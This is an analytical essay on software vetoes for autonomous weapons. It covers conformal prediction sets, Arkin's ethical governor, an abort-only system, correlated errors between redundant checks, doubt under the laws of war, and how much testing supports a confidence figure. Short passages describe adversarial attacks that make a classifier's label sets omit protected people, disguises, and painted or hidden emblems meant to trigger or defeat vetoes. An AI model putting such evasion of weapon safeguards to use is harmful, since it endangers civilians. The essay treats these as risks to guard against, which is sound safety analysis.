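The guarantee weakens further if the rules are incomplete. In one collection of photographs, the rules describe dogs by the same features as horses, and cars by the same features as trucks. The guaranteed coverage of the answers fell to 62%, although the measured coverage was 89%. A weapon's guarantee would weaken in the same way if its rules described soldiers and armed police by the same features.

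Deleting symbol combinations is risky when the rules are meant to veto attacks. Suppose one combination in the set includes a shepherd, but an overconfident network has produced an answer set that contains only "attack permitted". COCOCO would delete that combination because it leads to a different answer, which would also remove the reason for the veto. A weapon should instead apply its rules to every combination in the original set. With correct rules, this keeps the full coverage of $1-\beta$ but causes more needless vetoes.

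Bortolotti and colleagues also offer a version in which the user limits the size of the sets and the method calculates the coverage that remains. With at most two answers and five combinations for the X-rays, the guaranteed coverage was 82% for the answers and 77% for the combinations. That suits a doctor who can read only a short list. In a weapon, such a limit would remove plausible labels from the set.

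### The average and the rare group

Coverage is an average, so, like overall accuracy, it can look good even when the sets omit the true label for most members of a rare class. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) tested sets on photographs of skin lesions. The sets met the overall guarantee, but they contained the true label more often than required for harmless moles, the most common class, and less often than required for every other class, including melanoma.

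Applied researchers sometimes describe conformal sets as individualised, which Hullman and colleagues call a misinterpretation. Coverage is the average rate, over many images, at which the sets contain the correct label, and no method can guarantee that rate for every individual image without further assumptions. A lawyer who reads "95%" on a weapon's data sheet therefore cannot assume a 95% chance that the set for a particular person contains the correct label.

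Developers can ask for more by calculating a separate quantile for each class from that class's images alone. Each class then has its own guarantee:

$$P(Y \in C \mid Y = y) \ge 1 - \alpha \quad \text{for every class } y$$

This version suits a veto. A set that wrongly omits "combatant" usually leads to a needless veto, so developers need strict coverage only for protected classes. The guarantee for shepherds also holds however many shepherds there are, as long as they look like the ones in the calibration images. But the guarantee does not limit the share of attacks that are wrongful, because that share also depends on how rare combatants are.

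The method also needs at least 19 images of each class for 95% coverage, and at least 99 for 99%. With fewer, the quantile becomes infinite and the label enters every set. If the class is "surrendering soldier", the weapon never fires at anybody. This errs on the safe side, but it gives developers a reason to drop the class from the list, which would keep it out of every set.

Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, found that standard methods produce either small label sets that often miss rare classes or extremely large sets that cover them. They propose a compromise threshold, which would give a rare protected class less than its full coverage guarantee.

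*Conformal Prediction with Macro-Coverage Guarantees* (2026) guarantees the average of the classes' coverage rates, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. But with five classes, the average could be 95% while one class has only 75% coverage. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) uses the thresholds of other classes to estimate one for a class with no calibration images. It preserves only the overall guarantee, so the threshold for surrendering soldiers would be an informed guess.

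Guaranteeing coverage for each class separately does not guarantee it for groups within a class either. The prediction sets could include the label "civilian" for 99% of civilians but omit it for most mourners, who are a small share of civilians. Developers can add guarantees for such groups, with the same limits as multicalibration.

### When an enemy chooses the images

Exchangeability requires that the images in use could have come from the same source as the calibration images. Any distribution shift can violate this assumption, and an enemy can violate it deliberately. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) describes two attacks. One alters an image so that the prediction set omits the true label or makes the prediction look far more certain than it is. The other keeps the true label in the set but adds so many others that the set becomes useless.

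The second attack is enough to protect tanks, because the checker vetoes a strike when the set includes a protected label, but only the first attack can cause a missed veto.

Robust conformal prediction restores the guarantee for altered images by enlarging the sets, but only for changes up to a size the developers fix in advance. This helps against small changes to pixels, but a soldier who puts on a shepherd's coat changes far more of the image, and his set may include "shepherd" because he looks like one. If many soldiers did this, the weapon would rarely fire, and commanders would be tempted to lower the coverage, which would endanger real shepherds.

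### Hold fire, look again or ask a person

When a shield blocks every action, the system needs a fallback. Scarbro and colleagues list taking another reading, stopping, and alerting an operator as possible responses, but they don't study which to choose. They suggest measuring before deployment how often a system gets stuck with no permitted action. For a weapon, a commander could use that rate to estimate how many attacks the shield would block.

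Holding fire is the simplest response for a drone over a village, since a needless veto usually means only a lost opportunity. The consequences can be worse if soldiers are under attack and waiting for the drone's support.

Looking again can narrow a set such as {combatant, shepherd} to one label, but it can also invalidate the guarantee. If the drone circles until the rules permit an attack, each look adds another chance of wrongly leaving out "shepherd", as repeated frames do. Developers can correct for this by fixing the number of looks in advance and dividing the permitted error among them, which makes every set larger.

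If the system asks a person, much depends on how that person reads the set. Hullman and colleagues describe several strategies that people use or might use. In one, people form their own judgement first and then check whether it is in the set. An operator who already believes that the man is a combatant would find "combatant" in {combatant, shepherd} and could take it as confirmation, even though the set was the reason for the veto. In another, people choose only among the labels in the set, which helps if the set contains the true label but rules that label out if it doesn't.

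A set also does not show which of its labels is more likely. An image that scores 0.84 for "combatant" and 0.13 for "shepherd" produces the same set as one that scores 0.50 and 0.49. An operator who treats the labels in a set as equally likely would assume a 50% chance of each in both cases. Showing calibrated probabilities beside the labels would prevent this, but only if the probabilities are reliable in mission conditions.

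The measured benefit of showing people sets of plausible labels is small. Hullman and colleagues cite an image-labelling study that compared sets with a plain list of the top-scoring labels. Sets had their greatest advantage on unfamiliar pictures, where they raised the accuracy of people working with the AI by only four percentage points. People are most useful when they have information that the model lacks, such as a radio report of a funeral. If the operator has only the drone's picture and a few seconds, asking them may add little beyond formal approval.

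### When holding fire is the dangerous choice

Holding fire is not a safe default for a missile-defence battery. Suppose the plausible labels for an approaching object are {missile, friendly aircraft}. Firing is wrong if the object is an aircraft, as when a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003, but holding fire is wrong if it is a missile. Rules that require an action to be right for both labels therefore permit neither while the object approaches. If the software then holds fire by default, it acts as if the object were an aircraft.

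One option is to choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Hullman and colleagues report a proof that this is the best strategy for a cautious decision maker who has only the set of plausible labels. When a drone's target could be either a combatant or a shepherd, this usually means holding fire, because killing a shepherd is worse than sparing a combatant. For the battery, it can mean firing, as when the target could be either a missile that would kill 50 people in a barracks or an aircraft with a crew of two.

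But that rule gives the same answer when a missile is very unlikely. If the chance of a missile is 1%, firing leads to an average of 1.98 deaths and holding fire to 0.5. Firing leads to fewer deaths only if the chance is above about 4%, and the set {missile, friendly aircraft} does not show whether it is. To choose well, the battery needs the probability itself, and it has to be reliable at very low values.

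## Whether an imperfect veto still adds protection

For most weapons, unlike a missile-defence battery, holding fire does less harm than firing wrongly. This supports a simple argument for installing a rule checker even if it makes mistakes:

1. A veto can stop an attack but cannot start one.
2. Without the veto, the weapon would carry out the attacks that the veto stops.
3. At least some of those attacks are wrongful.

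If all three premises are true, the veto prevents some wrongful attacks and causes none, however often it errs.

Much of this reasoning comes from Ronald Arkin. His group described the ethical governor as a bolt-on component between a robot's controller and its actuators. Arkin also argues that a robot can wait when it is unsure of a target. But he does not recommend fielding an unreliable governor. In a chapter published by the UN disarmament office (UNODA, 2017), he wrote that ethical software for the battlefield was probably "a decade or two away".

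### A missile that recognises a red cross

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, come closer to making the whole argument. The two Australian defence researchers propose a minimal system called MinAI. A person chooses the target and orders the attack, and the weapon's software can only abort it. It aborts if the sensors detect something protected that the planners did not expect, such as a red cross, a sign of surrender or a wounded soldier. The weapon could also store the locations of schools, hospitals and religious sites. One of their examples is a guided bomb that hits a railway bridge just as a passenger train crosses it.

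They contrast this with Arkin's governor, which also judges proportionality and whether the rules of engagement require an attack. More rules need more interpretation, which they think makes the software itself more likely to introduce a fatal error.

The minimal system is also unaffected by an overconfident "soldiers" score, because it never has to establish that somebody is a combatant. Its rules forbid an attack when it detects an emblem, so the dangerous error is missing one. Developers can therefore set a low detection threshold and accept more needless vetoes.

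Suppose commanders order 1,000 strikes, of which 10 would be wrongful, and four of those 10 involve a visible emblem or a mapped site. If the system recognises three of the four and wrongly aborts 1% of the lawful strikes, it prevents three wrongful attacks and about 10 lawful ones. It does not protect people without an emblem, such as villagers burying a neighbour in an unmapped cemetery. Given the three premises, even this poor veto is better than none.

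### When stopping an attack causes harm

The first premise nearly holds for the minimal system. One exception is that an aborted missile still has to land somewhere, so its designers must provide a safe place for it. After an abort, the commander might also order a second strike with an older bomb that has a larger blast and no such software.

The argument that an imperfect veto still adds protection applies less well to the 2009 governor, because the governor's last step also chooses the weapon. The prototype tries the most effective weapon first. It moves to a weaker one only if the expected harm exceeds what its table allows or if every release position would violate a prohibition. In its hypothetical data, a 500-pound bomb endangers noncombatants within 2,000 feet, compared with 20 feet for a Hellfire missile. If the controller proposed the missile, the governor could replace it with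 the bomb. For the argument to hold, designers should let the governor refuse an attack or reduce its force, but never increase it.

### One error can pass both checks

Arkin's group wanted the governor "to force a second opinion" before a robot used lethal force. But the governor relies on the same perception system as the controller that proposes the attack. The governor first tests whether perception has discriminated a target. In the cemetery scenario, this test adds nothing, because the controller proposes an attack only after perception has done so. A second opinion there can come only from a source other than perception, such as the map or outside intelligence.

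Suppose two checks each miss 5% of protected people. If their errors are independent, both miss the same person in 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of cases. If they fail on exactly the same people, they miss 5% together, and the second check adds nothing. With an error rate of $p$ for each check and a correlation of $\rho$ between their errors, the general formula is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

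Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help ...?*, measured this correlation for small image networks. The table applies their approximate results to two checks that each miss 5%.

| Pair of checks | Correlation of errors | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 0.25% |
| Networks that see the object from different angles | 0.25 | 1.4% |
| Networks trained on separate images | 0.6 | 3.1% |
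| Networks trained on the same images | 0.7 | 3.6% |
| Identical errors | 1 | 5% |

A second network trained on the same images would remove less than a third of the misses. Adding a layer to one network or changing its starting weights made almost no difference. Penalising shared errors during training brought the correlation between the networks' errors below 0.3 only when their average accuracy on handwritten letters had fallen from 91% to about 72%.

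They also sorted the test images into eight equal groups by how confident the two networks were. In the most confident group of photographs, the correlation was at least 0.99, so the networks were almost always right or wrong together. In the least confident group, it was between 0.23 and 0.36. Confident errors are rare, and some may come from photographs that people had mislabelled. Still, a second network seems to help mainly when its confidence is low, so the rule checker needs to receive its confidence as well as its label.

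### Programs written separately

Engineers faced the same problem in ordinary software. In N-version programming, separate teams write versions of the same program, and the computer runs them all and uses the majority answer. The method should be very reliable if the versions fail independently.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this with a simple anti-missile program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions without consulting one another. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random cases.

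Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, about ten times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed together. Four programmers had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. The shared faults involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher cannot explain them. One explanation the researchers considered is that some parts of a problem are harder for everybody.

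Knight and Leveson published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* in response to strong objections from supporters of the method. They had claimed only that the method may be less reliable than theory predicts, and they warned that their result might not extend to other programs.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated an earlier experiment by having AI agents write versions of the same program and testing 48 of them on a million cases. Two or more versions failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Yet voting among three versions cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups of three never failed. Shared errors reduced the benefit of redundancy without removing it, which favours keeping an imperfect veto. The researchers traced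 most of the errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, and the word "combatant" is hard or ambiguous in the same way when it appears in a weapon's specification.

### Recent networks

The choice of a second network affects how often both networks err together. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, tested several object detectors in a driving simulator and counted both missed objects and false detections as errors. YOLOv8n erred on 19.4% of objects, and it erred together with a close relative, YOLOv11n, on 14.5%. FCOS and SSD, which have different designs, erred together on only 7.1%, though independent errors would have given about 4%. Gottschalk and colleagues may have found little benefit from changing the design because they changed it so little.

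Adding different detectors reduced shared errors more than adding cameras did. With one detector and five camera positions on the car, errors common to all five views fell to 9.7%. One camera with two different detectors did as well. Five different detectors reduced shared errors to 4.4%, but at least one of them erred on 37% of objects. If any of the five could veto an attack, the weapon would often hold fire needlessly.

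Different large language models also often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

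In one study, a model used to grade others overrated those less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it also gave. The questions were text, but a developer who used such a model to check a classifier's labels could have the same problem.

### Checks that fail for different reasons

Different kinds of sensor are more likely to fail independently. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) points out that radar works in bad weather but can be confused by metal objects, while a camera handles metal objects but can fail in bad weather. Even when fog affects both a camera and a laser scanner, it may lead the camera to miss an object and the scanner to report one that isn't there.

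Separate sensors help less when the fault lies in what connects them. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists software faults that freeze or delay data before the system combines them, and alignment errors that shift positions while every sensor appears healthy. In a weapon, such a shift could make a hospital inside the blast area appear to be outside it. Radar may confirm that ten people are standing in a field, but it cannot settle questions that the camera cannot, such as whether they are mourners.

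People and neural networks seem to make different mistakes. *LAION-C* (2025), which tested image networks on unfamiliar pictures, measured how much their errors overlap with people's. On a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, the results ranged from 0.15 to 0.45. If a person and a network each missed 5% of protected people and their errors overlapped that much, both would miss the same person in 1.0% to 2.4% of cases. This favours the minimal system, in which a person selects the target and a network checks it, over a design in which software does both.

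Maps can also help because clothing and fog do not affect them. But the map has to come from a different source than the target. In Minab, a list of protected sites drawn from the same database that supplied the target would have repeated the database's error.

Proving that two checks fail independently is difficult. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that showing a sufficiently low correlation between their failures takes about as much test data as testing the combined system directly. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli at NASA, similarly concludes that experiments cannot justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently when the software must almost never fail.

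This limits how much protection a commander can expect from a veto, but it does not make the veto harmful by itself, because two checks together never miss more than the better one alone. The case for an imperfect veto is therefore easier to challenge on its second premise, that the weapon would have been fired even without the veto.

### Attacks that the veto makes possible

The second premise is most plausible for weapons that armed forces already use. Without the minimal system, a cruise missile hits its coordinates regardless of what is there, so adding the check can save people who would otherwise be killed.

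A government might field an autonomous drone only because its veto made the drone seem lawful. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, Rosert and Sauer see a weakness in the common argument that such weapons should be banned because they cannot tell civilians from combatants, which implies that the weapons become acceptable once people consider them capable of doing so. A veto could create that belief without the ability. If the veto is the reason the drone was fielded, it should be judged against what the government would have done without the drone, and wrongful attacks that get past the veto would count against it.

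Even with an existing weapon, a trusted veto could lead commanders to attack more often. If the veto stops a share $v$ of wrongful attacks and everything else stays the same, the number of wrongful attacks rises once commanders order more than $1/(1-v)$ times as many attacks as before. The minimal system in the earlier example stopped three of 10 wrongful attacks, so an increase of about 43% in attacks ordered would cancel its benefit. A veto that stopped 90% would still reduce wrongful attacks until commanders ordered ten times as many attacks.

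An imperfect veto can increase wrongful attacks if operators trust it and supervise less carefully. Suppose careful operators catch 50 of every 100 wrongful attacks without a veto. If a veto catches 30 and the operators then catch only 20% of the remaining 70, 56 wrongful attacks go ahead instead of 50.

The evidence that this would happen consists of arguments rather than measurements. A 2020 article from NDU Press, the US National Defense University's publisher, warns that autonomous weapons could lower the threshold to war and desensitise soldiers to violence. Arkin's chapter for UNODA lists the military reasons for using robots, including needing fewer soldiers for a mission and fighting over larger areas. Those aims imply more attacks per supervisor, but they apply to robots with or without a veto.

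Galliott and Scholz warn that operators who rely on complex AI may lose their own moral judgement. They expect the minimal system to avoid this risk because normal targeting procedures continue. But an officer who knows the missile should abort near a hospital may check the target list less carefully, a possibility they do not test.

The closest public figures are for the US military's Maven, which could process five times as many targets a day once it included large language models. Those figures show how much software can speed up targeting, but a veto might slow it down. An armed force could measure the effect by recording how many strikes commanders order, and how long staff spend reviewing each one, before and after it installs a veto.

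Frequent needless vetoes could lead commanders to use the weapon less, or to switch off the rule causing them. Each rule in the 2009 governor has a status flag that allows operators to override it.

### False emblems

A veto triggered by protective emblems gives fighters a reason to misuse them. Soldiers could paint a red cross on an ammunition store, and the weapon would abort a lawful strike. If commanders respond to these needless vetoes by disabling the check, they can endanger civilians later.

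Galliott and Scholz reply that such deception is perfidy, which the law of war already forbids, and may even help expose those who use it. An armed force could compare the emblems it sees with the Red Cross's information and investigate any that do not match. The weapon would also log each aborted attack for later review.

The veto's strongest safeguard is that the weapon reacts only to an emblem the planners did not expect. If planners already know about the red cross on a roof and have judged it false, the weapon carries out the strike. This prevents a painted symbol from protecting an ammunition store indefinitely, but it also means the veto cannot catch the error if the planners are wrong. Comparing emblems with planners' records works better for hospitals than for ambulances, because ambulances move.

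An enemy might also deceive the network with markings that people do not notice. The paper considers a red cross that only the weapon can see and a pattern that hides a real one. It cites one experiment in which altered stop signs fooled a classifier every time, and another in which detectors recognised the signs every time. It concludes that such tricks are hard to carry out under real conditions but calls for more research.

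They also propose that countries share the software and its training images so that anyone can test them. Sharing would help an enemy fake a red cross, but it would also let outsiders find real emblems that the network misses, and a missed emblem is the more dangerous error for a hospital.

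## How much certainty the law asks for and testing can show

No matter how a rule checker uses its scores, somebody has to choose a number for it, such as the threshold for "combatant" or the coverage of the label sets. The laws of war contain rules for attackers who are unsure of a target, but none gives a number. An armed force that chooses its own number, such as 0.999, also has to show that the weapon achieves it.

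### The treaty rules on doubt

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and that 174 states have ratified. Article 50(1) defines a civilian as anyone who does not belong to the armed forces or a few similar groups, and in case of doubt "that person shall be considered to be a civilian". Article 52(3) covers objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as places of worship, homes and schools. An attacker who doubts whether such an object is contributing to military action must presume that it is not.

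Article 57 requires people who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm is excessive.

Because attackers must do everything feasible, the amount of doubt they may act on depends on what else they could do. A drone over a village can usually circle and look again, but a missile-defence battery with ten seconds left cannot. The same confidence score might therefore justify firing from the battery but not from the drone. The duty to cancel an attack matters most for a weapon that nobody watches after launch. Only its software could then detect that a soldier has surrendered or that mourners have arrived, so the duty is an argument for building in some kind of veto.

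Read literally, Article 50(1) would forbid an attack while any doubt remains. A softmax score never reaches 1, so a weapon that treated any lower score as doubt would never fire. Soldiers could rarely fire under that reading either, and states do not accept it.

### How states read "doubt"

When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that it would apply Article 50(1) only where substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the available information. It added that the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect their own troops.

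The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it. In its Law of War Manual, the official guide for its lawyers and commanders, the Pentagon long rejected a legal presumption of civilian status. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, a series of posts by specialists from a law-of-war centre at West Point, quotes the old reasoning, which was that a presumption could encourage defenders to neglect their duty to separate fighters from civilians, and that irregular fighters would exploit it. After two members of Congress objected, the Pentagon's general counsel confirmed in March 2022 that the department would review this position, according to another post in the series.

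The July 2023 version reversed it. Commanders now "must presume that persons or objects are protected" from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. According to the Lieber Institute's post on the new presumption, this is a starting point for the commander's good-faith judgement. The American wording is broader than the Protocol's in one respect, since it covers objects in general and not just those that normally serve civilian purposes.

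Specialists disagree about how much the Department of Defense's revision changed. A critic in the Lieber Institute series objects that the presumption goes beyond what the law requires, and cites a 2022 Army handbook that applied a single test of good faith, based on the available information, to every target. Michael Meier, the Army's special assistant for law of war matters, thinks the new wording describes American practice more accurately than the old, according to the Lieber Institute's post on uncertainty. The same post argues that attackers may act despite some doubt because states have always done so. Caroline Krass, the department's general counsel, presented the revision as adding clarity when it was released.

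It remains an open question how strongly information must "indicate" a military objective before a rule checker permits an attack. The ethical governor already has the same structure as the new American rule, since it blocks every attack until the symbol "target discriminated" appears. But that would be true whether the symbol required a classifier score of 0.95 or 0.55. A commander could in good faith treat a score of 0.7 as an indication, especially if nobody had told them that the classifier was overconfident.

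### Can doubt be a number?

Since software has to compare its scores with a threshold, it may seem natural to express legal doubt as a number. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) partly takes this approach. It starts from Bayesian epistemology, in which an agent gives each statement a degree of belief between 0 and 1 and revises it as evidence arrives. This allows for uncertain observations and connects beliefs to decisions.

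Devitt would let a drone act on degrees of belief only where the risk is low, as in navigation. Before using lethal force, it would need what the philosopher Ernest Sosa calls reflective knowledge. The belief must be true because a competent process produced it, and the system must understand how the belief came about. In one of Devitt's examples, a drone normally confirms targets with its own classifier, a human operator and outside intelligence. If it loses communications, the classifier's score may be as high as before, but the justification is weaker and the drone may have to withdraw.

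Devitt suggests that future weapons could reach reflective knowledge through nested probability models, in which a higher level estimates how far to trust a lower one. Suppose a classifier identifies a man as a combatant with a score of 0.95. Such answers are right 95% of the time when conditions resemble the tuning data and 60% of the time when they don't. If there is a 70% chance that conditions resemble the tuning data, the probability that he is a combatant is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.6, or about 0.85. Someone still has to supply the 70% and 60% figures, and Devitt leaves open how competent such a weapon must be before anyone releases it.

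Other writers ask what the decision-maker was justified in believing. *Artificial Intelligence and The Just War Proportionality Principle* (Chapa, 2022) uses philosopher Derek Parfit's distinction between evidence-relative and fact-relative permissibility. An attack is permissible in the evidence-relative sense if the evidence available at the time supports it, and in the fact-relative sense if the facts do. A commander who bombs farmers on strong but misleading evidence has acted permissibly in the first sense and wrongly in the second. Critics of purely fact-relative rules point out that they can't guide anyone's decision, because nobody has all the facts.

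Chapa, who works for the US Air Force, adds that better evidence reduces actual harm, because commanders can predict it more accurately. Armed forces therefore have a duty to reduce the uncertainty that AI introduces, by improving the algorithms and training commanders to foresee their failures. The essay is about proportionality, but the argument also applies to target identification. A commander who sees a confidence score of 0.97 and has no reason to distrust it may be justified in attacking, but the organisation was not justified in installing the classifier without measuring how often such scores were right.

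The history of bombing shows that a known error rate can inform legal judgement without being a legal limit. Engineers measure a bomb's precision by the radius within which half of the bombs land. That radius was roughly 1,200 feet for American bombers in the Second World War and 25 feet for laser-guided bombs in Southeast Asia. Commanders had to take these figures into account, but no rule set a maximum. The comparison is limited because a classifier's errors fall mainly on people who look like fighters, whereas a bomb's scatter does not depend on who is near the aiming point. A single average error rate hides that concentration.

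*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* argues that a weapon's reliability should be judged for a particular task and a particular user, not by a general score. A rifle that never jams in a laboratory may jam in a swamp and more often in a sandy desert, and a marine who keeps the sand out will get better results than a novice. An anti-radiation missile, which homes in on the strongest radio source it detects, behaves predictably even when it hits a civilian transmitter. The article attributes the fault to the people who launched it in the wrong place.

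This argument shows that a single score can't cover all conditions, but it doesn't rule out separate error rates for each task and setting. It also makes testing harder, because each setting needs its own evidence. The user's skill matters less once an autonomous weapon is in flight, because nobody can then correct the classifier the way a marine can clear a jammed rifle.

Even if the law gives no number, the weapon still uses one. Mission planners set a threshold for each class in the 2009 governor, and whoever approves a threshold of 0.95 accepts that, even with perfect calibration, up to 50 of every 1,000 identifications that pass it may be wrong. A vague standard is tolerable for soldiers partly because nobody can measure how certain they are, whereas a reviewer can read the software's confidence score. The best reason not to write a figure into the law is that developers would aim for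 it, and raising a score is much easier than raising accuracy.

### One man in a class of cases

A calibrated score of 0.95 describes a class of cases, whereas Article 50(1) is about "that person". The man on the screen belongs to many classes of cases at once, and each can have a different rate:

| Class of cases | Share who are combatants |
|---|---|
| Everyone the classifier scores 0.95 | 95% |
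| Those it scores 0.95 at dusk | 88% |
| Those it scores 0.95 at dusk beside an irrigation ditch | 40% |

All three figures could be correct at once. Calibration within groups would make the scores right for every listed group, but someone has to choose which groups to list. Narrowing the class further does not settle the matter either, because the narrowest class contains only this man, and its rate is either 0% or 100%.

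A high probability that a target is a fighter may not be enough. If an attacker has reliable intelligence that 95 of the 100 men in a village are fighters, the attacker could pick a man at random, without looking at anyone, and be 95% sure that he is a fighter. Few people would accept this as a reason to kill the man, because the attacker would be just as sure about any of the five civilians.

A condition for knowledge from the philosopher Robert Nozick, which Devitt discusses, explains the difference. A belief counts as knowledge only if the believer would not hold it if it were false. The village statistic fails this test for every man. A classifier does better, because most farmers would receive a low score. It fails for the farmer whose tool looks like a rifle, since he scores 0.95 whether or not he is a fighter. Nobody can tell from the score that his is one of those cases without other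 evidence, such as seeing him start to dig.

All evidence is statistical in the end, and a soldier who sees a rifle also reasons from what armed men in that area usually are. But a commander can add facts that the image lacks. If the commander knows that farmers there irrigate at night, that is information "available at the time" in the manual's sense, and a score of 0.95 does not take it into account.

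### Three thousand clean tests

Any of these standards, numerical or not, needs evidence of how often the weapon is wrong. The simplest evidence is a run of tests without an error. If a classifier's true error rate is $p$ and the tests are independent, the probability of no errors in $n$ tests is

$$P(\text{no errors}) = (1-p)^n$$

Testers want to know which error rates such a clean run makes implausible. By convention, they reject any rate that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05$, which is about −3. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

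$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 tests without an error, the error rate could still be about 3%, and after 1,000 it could be about 0.3%. The table gives the exact number of tests required for several error rates, both when the classifier makes no mistakes and when it makes one.

| Error rate to rule out | Tests needed with no errors | Tests needed with one error |
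|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 93 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,400 |

If a classifier passes 3,000 tests without an error, the 95% confidence that its error rate is below 1 in 1,000 describes the test procedure. A classifier with an error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 tests, so if 20 developers each submitted such a classifier, one would pass on average. A Bayesian analysis that starts by treating all error rates as equally likely gives almost the same limit, which can then be read as a 95% probability that the true rate is lower.

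Good classifiers can fail the same test. One that errs once in 10,000 cases has a 26% chance of making at least one mistake in 3,000. One that errs once in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has a 78% chance. To pass reliably, a developer therefore needs a classifier with about a tenth of the permitted error rate, or a longer test that allows a few errors.

The required number of clean tests applies separately to each class of person in each set of conditions. For example, six protected groups (farmers, medics, mourners, children, wounded soldiers and surrendering soldiers) in five conditions (day, dusk, night, fog and snow) make 30 combinations, which need 90,000 clean tests at 3,000 each. But if each of the 30 limits is set at 95% confidence, one or two may be wrong by chance. For 95% confidence that all 30 hold, each combination needs about 6,400 clean tests, which makes 192,000 in total.

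The tests must also be independent. If 3,000 images show only 100 people, and the classifier tends to be right or wrong about a person in every frame, the images may count for little more than 100 tests. Even if it made no errors, that would show only that its error rate is probably below about 3%. The images must also resemble those the weapon will process in use, which no tester can ensure when an enemy chooses what appears in front of the camera.

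Retraining changes the network's weights, so earlier test results no longer apply. Developers can reuse the test images only if nobody has used them to improve the new version. In practice, they study the errors and train the network to avoid them, which turns the test images into tuning data. A force that retrained its classifier every three months would need to collect and label four new test sets a year.

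### Testing a score of 0.999

A score of 0.999 implies one wrong answer in 1,000. Testers check this by collecting answers with that score and verifying each one. A perfectly calibrated classifier would average three errors in 3,000 such answers and make none only 5% of the time. With three errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is about 1 in 390. Testers who get exactly the expected result therefore can't rule out an error rate about two and a half times what the score implies.

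Also, if one answer in ten scores 0.999, the testers must label 30,000 images to find 3,000 with that score. The labels must be more accurate than the classifier. If analysts mislabel one person in 200, a set of 3,000 contains about 15 wrong labels, far more than the classifier's three real errors.

The requirement rises where combatants are rare. In the earlier example with one combatant per hundred people, the planner needed a threshold of about 0.9995, and supporting that score takes about 6,000 correct answers in a row.

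A figure of 99.9% on a weapon's data sheet could also mean that the classifier correctly spares 999 of every 1,000 civilians. Three thousand tests on civilians without an error could establish this. But if the classifier recognises 95% of combatants, and one person in a hundred is a combatant, about 9% of the people it identifies as combatants are still civilians. A lawyer has to ask whether the tests measured the share of civilians spared or the share of identifications that were correct.

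Few real images exist for some classes. Nobody has footage of 3,000 different soldiers surrendering at night in fog, and staged footage would show actors in a few places. Simulation can supply any number of scenes, but the resulting limit on the error rate applies to simulated images. It holds on the battlefield only if those images mislead the classifier in the same ways and as often as real ones do.

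### What the Pentagon requires

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023). It requires rigorous verification and validation of hardware and software, and realistic tests, to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon should also be robust enough to minimise failures that lead to unintended attacks. When developers change a system, they must test again to check that critical safety features have not degraded. The directive does not define sufficient confidence as an error rate or a number of tests.

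These rules may have changed. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported in June 2026 that President Trump had ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive by early September. Some Democrats in Congress feared that the administration wanted to weaken the safety rules. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the previous update, was less concerned because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. A Senate defence bill would write some of the directive's testing rules into law. It would also make the Pentagon report incidents with autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety tests with Congress, which would give outsiders some basis for judging how much confidence the tests justify.

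The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, concludes that how much testing is enough depends on the context, including urgency, risk, scale and how predictable the system has to be. It advises the Air Force to be guided, but not unduly constrained, by the precautionary principle, and warns that methods developed for aircraft and missiles do not transfer directly to AI.

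The committee also distinguishes parts that engineers can prove correct, such as a route-planning algorithm, from parts they cannot, such as a neural network that detects targets. A rule checker resembles the route planner, so testers should spend most of their effort on the classifier. Testing the classifier alone is still not enough. The committee expects the hardest systems to test to be those in which people and software share a task, such as an operator working with a software veto.

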